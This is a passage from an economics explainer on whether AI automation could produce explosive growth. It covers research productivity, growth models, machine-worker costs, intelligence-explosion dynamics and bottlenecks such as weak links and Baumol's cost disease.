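| Sales growth of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

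The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cotton is an exception to this decline in research productivity. In cancer research, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. A trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but only about one in 2006. The figures for firms are the least reliable because they are based on sales, which can grow for many reasons besides invention.

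Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews later studies that found similar declines among firms in Germany and China, and mixed results for Japanese industries. He also considers two objections. The first is that researchers may have turned to goals that the study does not measure, such as crops that survive drought. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, and he does not believe it fell that far. The second is that we should expect a constant number of people to add a constant number of ideas, so the percentage rate would fall over time. Clancy replies that researchers also get better equipment as the economy grows, and that people care about the percentage rate in any case.

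To compare fields, Bloom and colleagues estimate β, the percentage by which research productivity falls each time technology improves by 1%. It is about 3.4 for the American economy and only 0.2 for chips. If technology starts out growing at 2% a year and the number of researchers stays constant, a β of 3.4 means that growth falls to about 0.35% a year after 70 years. On this account, the steady 2% happened to result from rapid growth in research effort and would not have lasted without it.

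### When output stopped producing people

Research effort grew by about 4% a year, which was enough to hold growth steady but not to accelerate it. One explanation for why research effort did not grow faster is demographic. Kremer described a loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. In Davidson's account, this loop broke in about 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer. The growth rate of output per person at the frontier stopped rising around 1900.

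The same change reached the rest of the world later. By DeLong's figures, world population growth rose from 0.6% a year in the nineteenth century to 0.9% in the first half of the twentieth, peaked between 1950 and 1975, and then fell to 1.6% in the last quarter of the century. Growth in total world output stopped accelerating in the 1960s, at about the time population growth peaked. Machines could not make up for the slower population growth because tractors could replace farmhands but not the people who design better tractors.

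This explanation fits the timing both at the frontier and for the world, which counts in its favor. But this is weaker evidence than two separate successes would be, because economists knew both dates before they proposed the explanation, and part of the world's post-war peak came from rebuilding and from poor countries copying rich ones.

The two explanations are compatible. The growing difficulty of research explains why more researchers did not bring faster growth, and the fall in birth rates explains why their number did not grow faster. Since the American population grew by only about 1% a year, most of the increase in research effort came from devoting a larger share of people and money to it. That share can't rise forever, so Davidson also considers a long slowdown plausible if population growth keeps falling and nothing replaces human researchers.

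### If researchers could be manufactured

In the model that Bloom and colleagues use, steady growth in technology requires research effort to grow about β times as fast. For technology to improve by 30% every year with β at 3.4, each year's effort would have to be about 2.4 times the last (1.3^3.4). No human population could supply that much growth in effort. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu puts the biological limit on population growth at around 5% a year. Machines might supply it, at least for a time. According to Clancy and Besiroglu, the computation used to train AI systems doubled every six months in the decade before 2023, a factor of four a year, though it started from very little.

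If ideas keep getting harder to find, manufactured researchers would raise growth for as long as their numbers kept multiplying, and growth would then fall back. The demographic explanation, however, suggests that output could once again fund more researchers, in which case Davidson expects by default that growth would start to accelerate again, as it did before 1880.

The strength of that loop would depend heavily on β. With β at 3.4, each doubling of technology takes more than ten times as much research as the one before. For chips, each doubling takes only about 1.15 times as much. Yudkowsky lacked this number when he imagined machines taking over the design of their own chips, a scenario in which progress runs away if the factor is below 2. At 1.15, computing power in his scenario becomes infinite in just under five years. But this calculation assumes that machines can do all the work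 of chip research and that their speed rises in step with the number of transistors. In the economy as a whole, faster researchers alone would fall far short of producing runaway growth, and the outcome would depend on how quickly the economy could also build more of them.

Both explanations assume that a shortage of ideas kept growth at 2%. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, stresses how slowly businesses adopt existing ideas. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power, and automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace hand-operated ones. But a delay alone does not hold down the growth rate, because a faster flow of inventions still raises growth once they spread. Slow adoption would cap growth if firms could absorb only a certain amount of change each year. A century of 2% growth is consistent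 with either such a cap or a shortage of ideas, and more researchers would help only with the shortage.

### The fastest national economies

Single countries have grown much faster than the world ever has, some of them by well over 30% a year.

| Episode | Growth of total output | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| China, about 1980–2010 | About 10% a year | Existing technology and a move from farms to factories |
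| Japan, 1950–1973 | More than 9% a year | Rebuilding, then existing technology |
| West Germany, late 1940s | Well over 10% a year | Recovery from wartime collapse |
| United States, 1941–1943 | More than 15% a year | Idle workers and factories turned to war production |
| Guyana, 2020–2024 | About 40% a year | Offshore oil |

In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argues that East Asia's double-digit growth is a reason not to give faster growth a very low prior probability. Clancy grants that it makes such growth somewhat more likely, but replies that nobody attributes these booms to a sudden influx of intelligence. Such booms also end once a country catches up with the frontier, because it then has nothing left to copy. A country that starts at a tenth of the frontier's income per person and grows by 10% a year while the frontier grows by 2% catches up in about 30 years. Growth usually slows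 well before then, as it did in Japan after 1973 and in China after 2010.

Growth from postwar recovery runs out in a similar way. Bombing and the breakdown of trade had cut German output far below what the country could produce, but its engineers still knew how to run a steelworks. Repairing a bridge or a rail line could bring a whole factory back into use, so early investments raised output enormously, and later ones raised it less.

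The American war economy is a more interesting case because the United States was already at the technological frontier. It grew faster than China ever has over a comparable period, but it started with millions of people unemployed and much industrial capacity idle after the Depression. Growth fell once those workers and factories were back in use, and output shrank when the war orders ended. The boom shows how quickly a rich country can use spare capacity, and a fully employed economy would not have a similar one.

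Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people, began producing offshore oil in December 2019. Its economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 alone, though the non-oil economy grew far more slowly. Foreign companies brought in the technology and the floating production vessels, and most of the oil is exported. Growth of this kind lasts as long as companies keep opening new fields. Equatorial Guinea's economy more than doubled in 1997 after similar discoveries, but it has shrunk in most years since 2013.

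None of these countries had to find out what would work. A firm can visit a steelworks before copying it, which spares it many of the failed attempts that a firm at the frontier has to pay for. The oil states also depend on other countries to sell them equipment and buy what they produce. If every country raised its oil output by 60% in a year, the price would collapse. The world as a whole has nobody to copy or sell to, so these growth rates are weak evidence of how fast it could invent.

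The fastest growth on record gives evidence of how fast people can build. The county that became Shenzhen had around 300,000 inhabitants when China opened it to foreign investment, and the city had more than ten million by 2010, so its population doubled about every six years for three decades. American factories made roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 90,000 in 1944. The need to build things did not prevent growth of 10% a year over a generation, or much faster growth in one industry for a few years. Neither case sets an upper limit on the speed of building, because both relied on human workers, who had to be housed, trained and paid.

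The evidence on institutions is more mixed. China began to grow quickly within a few years of its first market reforms in 1978, so a country doesn't always need generations to prepare. But many other poor countries had access to the same foreign technology and grew much more slowly. More inventions may not solve the problem in countries where institutions are holding back growth.

### Fast-growing parts of slow economies

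Some activities have grown by tens of percent a year for decades in economies that grew by 2% or 3%. Chip density, the best-known example, has grown by 35% a year. Scientific output has also grown faster than income. According to Bloom and colleagues, annual publications of cancer trials rose 14-fold between 1975 and 2006, or about 9% a year, but the years of life saved from cancer each year did not rise comparably.

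Hanson has remarked that fast processes of this kind nearly always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. A small industry can double its spending quickly because it draws workers, materials and customers from the rest of the economy. Suppose an industry makes up 1% of the economy and its sales grow by 35% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. After about 16 years, it would be as large as the rest of the economy. Long before then, it would have trouble finding workers to hire or customers with money left to spend.

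Computing has grown for longer than that because its prices fell almost as fast as its power rose. Charles Jones's slides show that information technology has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% of American value added since 1985. Computing power could rise a hundred-million-fold while the economy grew 2% a year partly because people valued each additional unit of computing power much less.

In Hanson's own history of growth, farming and industry are exceptions to the limit he describes. They kept growing until they were most of the economy because they produced much of what they needed to expand. Harvests fed more farmers, and factories made equipment for more factories. Computing has never supplied its own growth in this way, because chips do not build chip plants or mine the materials for them. An AI industry would run into Hanson's limit if it still had to hire people for such work, but might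 avoid it if its machines did the work.

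## Growth theory: what changes when machines can do all the work

Growth theory can describe what would happen if machines did all the work that people now do, including building chip plants. The result depends on which inputs are what Davidson calls accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. Machines are accumulable because people can invest output in them. Human workers were accumulable when more food meant more children, but not once richer families began to have fewer.

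### Why growth stays bounded while people do the work

Let a be the share of accumulable inputs in production, so that 1% more of them raises output by a percent. Workers supply the rest, and 1% more of them raises output by (1 − a) percent. Technology that is 1% better raises output by 1%. If output grows at rate g and the workforce at rate n, then

g = growth of technology + a × growth of accumulable inputs + (1 − a) × n.

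If people invest a constant share of output, accumulable inputs grow as fast as output does, at rate g. If they also spend a constant share on research, research grows at g too. Technology then improves at r × g, where r is the returns to research, the percentage by which technology improves in the long run when research input grows by 1%. Substituting gives g = r·g + a·g + (1 − a)·n, or

g(1 − a − r) = (1 − a)·n.

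With a = 0.4, r = 0.3 and n = 1%, growth is 0.6% / 0.3, or 2% a year.

The sum a + r measures the strength of the feedback. Suppose it is 0.7 and output rises by 1% from an outside cause. Investing the extra output in machines and research raises output by another 0.7%, investing that gain adds a further 0.49%, and so on. The increases shrink each round and total about 3.3%, including the first 1%. Sustained growth therefore needs a continuing outside source, which the growing workforce provides. If a + r is above 1, each increase is larger than the last and growth accelerates without an outside source.

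| a | r | n | a + r | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.7 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.3 | any | 1.3 | None; growth accelerates |

When machines can do all the work, a is 1 and no positive g satisfies the equation. Davidson explains why the feedback is then so strong. Doubling the factories and everything that works in them doubles output with the same designs, because any number of factories can use a design at once. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

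Realistic values of r are well above what this requires. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, or 1/3.1, because Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity falls by about 3.1% for each 1% improvement in American technology. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates once a exceeds 0.68. Land and other things that nobody can accumulate could therefore account for almost a third of production without preventing the acceleration. If r were only 0.1, they could account for no more than a tenth.

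The 2% in the example is growth of total output, so output per person grows by 1%. Output per person grew faster than that in the United States, partly because the country put a rising share of its people and money into research, which cannot continue in a steady state. The estimate of r is also based on the number of researchers rather than spending on research. Researchers' wages rise with incomes, so a constant share of output buys a constant share of the workforce, and research grows at n instead of g. With the same numbers, total output then grows by 1.5% a year. Machine researchers need not become more expensive as people get richer, so automation would strengthen the feedback from output to research as well as the feedback from output to labor.

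### How well the theory fits the past

Davidson is about 75% confident that human population growth ultimately drove the recent period of steady growth in income per person. Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another provides some evidence for the loop between people and ideas. The regions' ranking by technology level in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which would help explain both its population and its technology.

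Steady growth has proved surprisingly hard to explain in other ways. In most models where the economy itself produces technology, growth is steady only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Otherwise it fades or keeps accelerating. For example, with a constant workforce, a + r in the equation above would have to equal exactly 1.

The economist Pietro Peretto proposed a way around this. In his model, research has increasing returns, but new firms enter just fast enough to spread the research thinly and keep growth steady. If markets do this, they might also absorb the extra research that machines produce. Davidson doubts the model because the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, whereas many industries have become more concentrated. The model also implies that a ban on new firms would make output infinite in finite time. Davidson still takes the model as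 a reason to give steady growth somewhat more weight.

Erdil and Besiroglu also allow that institutions may matter more than the number of workers, in which case adding machine workers would have less effect. These doubts apply more to the research loop than to the simpler arithmetic of investment.

### What a machine worker costs

The condition a + r > 1 determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast growth is to begin with. With fixed technology and machines doing all the work,

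growth = savings rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Capital in a rich economy is worth roughly three years of output, so each dollar of capital produces about 33 cents a year. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3%. At present, such growth would fade without better technology or more workers, since there would be nobody to run the new machines. Once machines run themselves, it could continue with a constant population and no new ideas. Full automation alone could therefore leave growth near today's rate. If each dollar of capital produced $1.50 a year instead, growth would be 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.05, or about 32%.

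Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, describe fully automated production as a case in which machines can self-replicate. How fast they do so depends on what they cost. Erdil and Besiroglu consider machines that are as productive as the average American worker, in an economy where labor accounts for 70% of production and technology is fixed. Ignoring wear, growth exceeds 30% a year if

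cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the savings rate. They estimate the cost at $15,000, from the computer prices of 2023 and a rough estimate that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. People would then have to save 20% of output, which is normal in Western countries.

| Cost of a machine worker | Savings rate needed for 30% growth | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 20% | Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate |
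| $37,500 | 38% | Cost implied by their example chip |
| $115,000 | 83% | $15,000 plus an industrial robot at $100,000 |
| $150,000 | 100% | A brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second |

The second row comes from checking their calculation. Their example is a $30,000 chip that uses another $30,000 of electricity over three years and does the work of about 1.6 brains, which makes $37,500 per worker. They estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would soon close this gap. Over the 10 to 20 years they thought AI might need to become capable enough, hardware would become one or two orders of magnitude cheaper. Better software could lower the cost further, since there is no particular reason to think the brain uses its computation as efficiently as possible.

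Growth depends heavily on how quickly capital wears out, and chips may last only a few years. If 30% of all capital wore out each year, growth in the second example would fall from 32% to 7.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people would then have to save 40% of their income to reach 30% growth, a saving rate that some East Asian countries have achieved.

A less obvious assumption is that machine workers can produce with very little equipment. The model's figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers imply that each American worker has about $420,000 of buildings and equipment. In a model of this kind, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to workers and 30% to other capital, which leaves each $15,000 machine worker with about $6,400 of equipment. The formula assumes that extra workers can smoothly replace equipment, but no modern economy has tried to produce with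 so little equipment per worker. If every machine worker needed as much equipment as a person has now, making the workers cheaper would hardly change the total cost of a worker and its equipment. Each dollar of capital would still produce about a third of a dollar a year, and growth would stay near 3%.

Increasing returns to research could raise growth from there, but slowly. For growth to rise from 3% to 30%, output per dollar of capital would have to rise from 33 cents to $1.40, so technology would have to become about 4.2 times better. With r at 0.3, that improvement would take about 120 times as much research. Even if research expanded as output accelerated, this would take roughly half a century. Growth of 30% soon after automation therefore requires machine workers that are cheap and need little equipment, while the research loop mainly affects growth later on.

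### Whether investors would pay for it

So far, the savings rate has been an assumption. In 1998, Hanson asked what would make people invest enough for very fast growth. In his model, investors want a return equal to their impatience, about 3% a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per person. Growth raises the return they want because people who expect to be richer later would rather spend more now. If consumption per person grows 2% a year, they want a 5% return. An investor also keeps only part of what a project earns for society, since others copy it. Hanson guessed that this share, which he called i, was about half.

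Let s now be the share of all capital, including people's skills, that goes into making more capital. If p is the rate of impatience and n is population growth, his equations give

growth of total output = s × (p − n) / (i − s).

With p at 3%, n at 1.4% and i at 0.5, the numbers are as follows. The first row matches his estimates for 1995.

| Share of capital making more capital | Total return on the worst project that gets funded | Growth of total output |
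|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 48% | 80% | 38% |

At the top of the table, better projects mainly lead people to invest more, so returns rise only a little. As s approaches i, people have less room to increase investment, so further improvements in technology raise returns and speed up growth instead. Hanson's condition for a singularity is that s comes very close to i. This requires projects to benefit outsiders on balance, because otherwise i would be at least 1 and s could not get close enough to it. The return on the worst funded project must also become very large.

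Hanson thought this last requirement was the hardest to meet. A technology that greatly improves some projects may not affect growth, because investors race to be first and start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return. For example, the owner of the *Batman* films can count on a profitable sequel, but many people had already spent money trying to create a popular series. To raise returns on the worst project, a technology has to improve almost every kind of capital. Computers had not done this by 1998, and Hanson doubted that any single invention would do so quickly.

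Cheap machine workers might raise returns on investment enough for explosive growth, because nearly every project needs labor. If a dollar of capital produced $1.50 a year and 5% of it wore out, it would earn 145% a year. An investor who kept only half of that would still get more than twice the 33% return that Hanson's rule requires when consumption per person grows by 30% a year. In this model, impatience would not prevent explosive growth if machine workers were that productive.

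Hanson also extrapolated his estimates of s/i, which had risen from 34% in 1825 to 68% in 1995 and would approach 100% around 2150. Nick Bostrom objected that the extrapolation rested on only three data points if a very crude figure for 1750 was excluded. He added that people might have saved more because wars, plagues and greedy monarchs had become less of a threat to their savings. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic and said he had offered it mainly to show where the economy had been. The equations don't depend on the extrapolation, but they can't provide a date without it.

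### Growth before machines can do everything

Davidson discusses a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Faster growth lasts only if automation continues or becomes complete. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a temporary rise could still be explosive. In their example, machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people and other resources move to the remaining 10%. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 58% a year if that increase took ten years, and would average more than 30% only if it took less than about 18 years.

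They consider this argument weaker than their others. It treats machines' contribution to the automated tasks as unlimited, whereas they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Nobody knows what share of tasks would remain, either, and people might take many decades to adopt the machines. (The effect of tasks that resist automation depends heavily on how poor a substitute the other tasks are.)

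*GATE* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, presents a larger model that combines AI development, automation and investment. Companies spend money on chips and better algorithms, AI becomes able to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the model's standard settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. For growth to exceed 30% a year, AI must be able to do about 50–70% of tasks. Growth can be this fast while people still do many of the tasks because the number of machine workers increases so quickly.

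Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles. AI companies could capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and workers whose tasks AI took over could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

The model's forecasts for particular years are much less believable. Its standard settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. The same settings implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of its output. The $500 billion Stargate project, then the most prominent AI investment plan, was a fiftieth of that. Two of the added obstacles lowered the ideal investment only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but investors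 may know about obstacles the model leaves out, such as the need for robots and the time businesses take to adopt new technology.

This discrepancy weakens the growth results too, because the model needs large investments to build the machine workers. An economy that invested far less could have AI capable of half of all tasks but too few chips to run it widely. The model also has omissions that lower its growth estimates. In particular, it leaves out growth in general productivity, so AI in the model does not speed up research in the rest of the economy.

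Most of the numbers in these models come from an economy in which people do the work:

| Quantity | Usual value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accumulable inputs today | 0.3 to 0.4 | Measured from the share of income that goes to owners of capital |
| The same share after full automation | 1, or somewhat less with land | Assumed |
| Returns to research | About 0.3 | Measured for human researchers, assumed for machines |
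| Savings rate | 20% to 25% | Measured, but assumed to stay the same when growth changes |
| Cost of a machine worker | $15,000 to $150,000 | Measured chip prices, an uncertain estimate of the brain's computation, and an assumption that software will be as efficient |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 in GATE | A judgment; measurements between capital and labor range from 0.45 to 0.87 |

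### Feedback between industries

A single r for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. For computer chips, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies an r of about 5. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of industries in which research and automation in one make research in the others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns: technological feedback from one field of research to another, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.

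A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the two feedback loops add up. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads to 0.5% better chips, and that 1% better chips lead to 1.5% better software. The original 1% then leads to a further software improvement of only 0.75%, and the feedback fades. If the higher output also pays for enough research to improve software by another 0.3%, the further improvement is 1.05% and progress accelerates, which neither loop would have achieved alone.

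Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. It produced a singularity within six years when software research was fully automated and other sectors had only 5% automation. Erdil and Besiroglu's model instead required accumulable inputs to make up more than two-thirds of production. A small amount of automation elsewhere can be enough in the simulation because software progress drives much of the acceleration, so the forecast depends on software research remaining as productive as it has been recently. Davidson and colleagues' finding that bottlenecks don't overturn the result also assumes that the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

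### AI that improves AI

In the most extreme version of the argument, AI improves its own software while the number of chips stays the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains how recent models produce runaway progress in this case. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. No other input accumulates, so a in the earlier condition is zero, and runaway progress requires r for software research to exceed 1. The American economy's r, about 0.3, would be far too low.

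Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that software has to become more efficient and more capable at once. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research, and greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises research capacity only about sixfold, because human researchers limit the rest. At 90% of tasks, the ceiling is about 370-fold. But if AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and research capacity cannot exceed what the human researchers and the existing AI workforce could do together.

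Both kinds of progress therefore need returns above 1. Using recent data on AI, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw from the uncertainty in these inputs. The result depends most on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

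An explosion in this sense could also be gradual. With returns of 1.07, a tenfold increase in cumulative research would eventually make progress only about 17% faster. With returns of 2.52, it would make progress about 33 times faster. Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the power needed to train new systems and run experiments. Those needs might hold back progress even if both conditions are met.

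Ord questions the mathematics that turns acceleration into a singularity. The usual models make the speed of progress proportional to a power of the current level, so any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Other equations behave differently. If A is the level of AI and

dA/dt = A × log A,

the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite at any finite date. Economists who use a power law rule this case out from the start.

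He also draws attention to the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. If building and testing a new system always takes six months, ten generations take five years, and AI's capabilities are still finite after that, however much each generation improved. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. This happened in Yudkowsky's example of computers designing faster computers because each doubling took half as long as the last. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can't get any shorter.

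This makes a singularity in the mathematical sense less likely, but it doesn't rule out growth above 30% a year. An economy that grew tenfold every six months would far exceed that rate without ever becoming infinite. How improvements in software reach the rest of the economy matters more for growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, making machine workers ten times cheaper would raise growth about fivefold, before allowing for wear. This assumes that computing is their main cost. If a $15,000 machine worker also needed a $100,000 robot, even free software and chips would cut the combined cost by only 13%.

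## Bottlenecks and physical limits

The $100,000 robot is a bottleneck, or weak link. A bottleneck is a task or resource that limits the whole however much the rest improves. The strongest argument that growth would stay bounded after AGI rests on such limits. Making most products takes many steps, so doing some of them extremely well helps little while others remain slow.

Economists often illustrate weak links with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. Conversable Economist recounts how the accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production. In an example closer to AI, Charles Jones writes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one.

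As some tasks become cheap, spending shifts to those that don't. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and Jones (2025) concludes from it that growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve. The Foundation for American Innovation essay gives the example of televisions, which have become cheaper while health care and child care have become more expensive. Similarly, if AI made all office work nearly free, office work would become a small part of the economy, and improving it further would hardly affect growth.

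### How much a weak link can hold back

Suppose that tasks worth 10% of costs stay human and all the others become free. The workers and equipment from the automated tasks can then move to the remaining ones, each of which gets ten times as much of both. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, output rises tenfold and then stops. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the unlimited supply of free tasks makes up for part of the shortage in the others, which raises output by another factor of ten. That gives the hundredfold rise in Erdil and Besiroglu's example. In general,

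largest possible output ÷ present output = f^(−1/(1−σ)),

where f is the share of costs that stays human and σ is the elasticity, which must be below 1. The figures in brackets show average yearly growth if the whole rise takes 20 years.

| Share that stays human | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times (7%) | 7 times (10%) | 16 times (15%) | 102 times (26%) |
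| 10% | 10 times (12%) | 27 times (18%) | 100 times (26%) | 2,150 times (47%) |
| 5% | 20 times (16%) | 72 times (24%) | 400 times (35%) | 21,700 times (65%) |

Most of these rates are below 30%, but all are far above today's. They also depend on the assumption that machines can do unlimited work. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if machines added at most nine times the present input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than tenfold.

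Most of the gain from automation comes when the last few tasks are automated. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, reducing the share of tasks done by people from 50% to 49% raises output by about 4%, while reducing it from 2% to 1% quadruples output. If machines took over one percentage point of the original tasks each year and did them for free, annual growth would stay below 30% until people were doing only about 8% of the tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that slow automation would probably delay explosive growth, not prevent it, but this holds only if machines eventually take over nearly all tasks.

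The elasticity matters as much as the remaining share, and economists have only indirect evidence about it, mostly from studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for tasks, partly because one survey of the literature reports that figure for capital and labor. They argue that such estimates are too high for tasks, since a firm replacing labor with capital can also switch whole tasks from people to machines. They also cite the small share of income that goes to computers, which has fallen since about 2000 even though computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce that decline, but the decline doesn't establish whether the figure is 0.3 or 0.7. With 10% of tasks left to people, 0.3 implies a 27-fold rise and 0.7 a 2,150-fold one.

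### Why steady automation can mean steady growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of weak links to research as well as production. Clancy gives a simple version of their model in his debate with Besiroglu. In this version, inventing enough to sustain 2% annual growth requires many tasks, from forming theories to working out how to manufacture the result, and all of them are necessary. Each task takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find.

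Suppose machines take over half of the research tasks. If the people who used to do them stay idle, research goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. If they retrain and join the remaining tasks, each of those gets twice as many people and research takes half the time. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the remaining tasks get about 1% more people, which just offsets the growing difficulty of research and keeps growth at 2%.

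In this model, growth can become explosive if automation speeds up a great deal or if machines take over every research task. On Clancy's numbers, research gets 1% harder for every 2% of growth. Sustaining 30% growth through faster automation, with a constant workforce, would therefore require machines to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, leaving people with only 7% of the original tasks after 20 years.

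Clancy thinks the model fits the twentieth century well. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators. Those people moved to other jobs, and growth remained steady. Rising wages also gave firms a growing incentive to automate the remaining work, but that did not raise growth either. He doubts that automating cognitive work will be very different.

Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and often required expensive changes to the rest. An AI that could do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once, with fewer such changes. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine, whereas developers can improve AI partly by buying more computing power. These are good reasons to expect faster automation, though they apply best to office work.

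He also thinks Clancy underestimates what machines can contribute before they can do everything. If they could do 75% of tasks, he thinks ten times as many machine workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs. The effect depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, tripling the machines' work would double output even if nobody changed jobs. At one-third, even unlimited machine work would only double it.

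### What happens when economists put in numbers

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* is the most detailed attempt to measure these effects. Jones and Tonetti start with extreme cases. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with their elasticity of 0.3, making all of it free would raise GDP by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and AI could do an unlimited amount of it, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

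Those calculations assume that the displaced workers stay idle. If all the office workers moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive as the existing workers there, output in the same model would rise by about 48%. Even that would be a small gain from automating all cognitive work. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 2 percentage points a year to growth.

Jones and Tonetti then model continued automation, in which each advance funds research that leads to more automation. Since 1950, machines' productivity in American business has risen 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In one scenario, where machines keep improving this way, growth in income per person rises only from 2% now to 2.5% in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

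In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is nearly 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. This scenario starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are probably too early even if automation speeds up.

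In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can take over every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their work. In the scenario based on American business, though, these two paths are almost identical for 75 years, so growth figures from the coming decades might not show which path the economy is on.

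This scenario is also closer to runaway growth than its slow start suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, the feedback between output and automation has a strength of

(0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%,

where the automation rate is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. A value above 1 leads to explosive growth. With σ at 0.3, the threshold is a rate of 1.75%, and the historical rate was about 1.7%. In the version where people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, their full model has growth rising very slowly towards 19% a year. Weak links in this model mainly delay fast growth. They prevent it permanently only if some tasks can never be automated.

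These results come from a preliminary draft and rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

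Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to the paper, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than in either scenario. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links. Surveys reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation, since experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how fast AI will advance.

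### Limits on output, limits on growth, and delays

An obstacle can cap output, limit its growth rate, or only delay the start of fast growth. A cap far above today's output would leave room for many years of explosive growth, though people often treat any cap as ruling it out. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that people have built on 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. They also estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries at least a thousand times as much energy as the world uses (their two estimates of this ratio differ by a factor of about ten).

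| Ceiling on output | Room above today | Years of 30% growth before reaching it |
|---|---|---|
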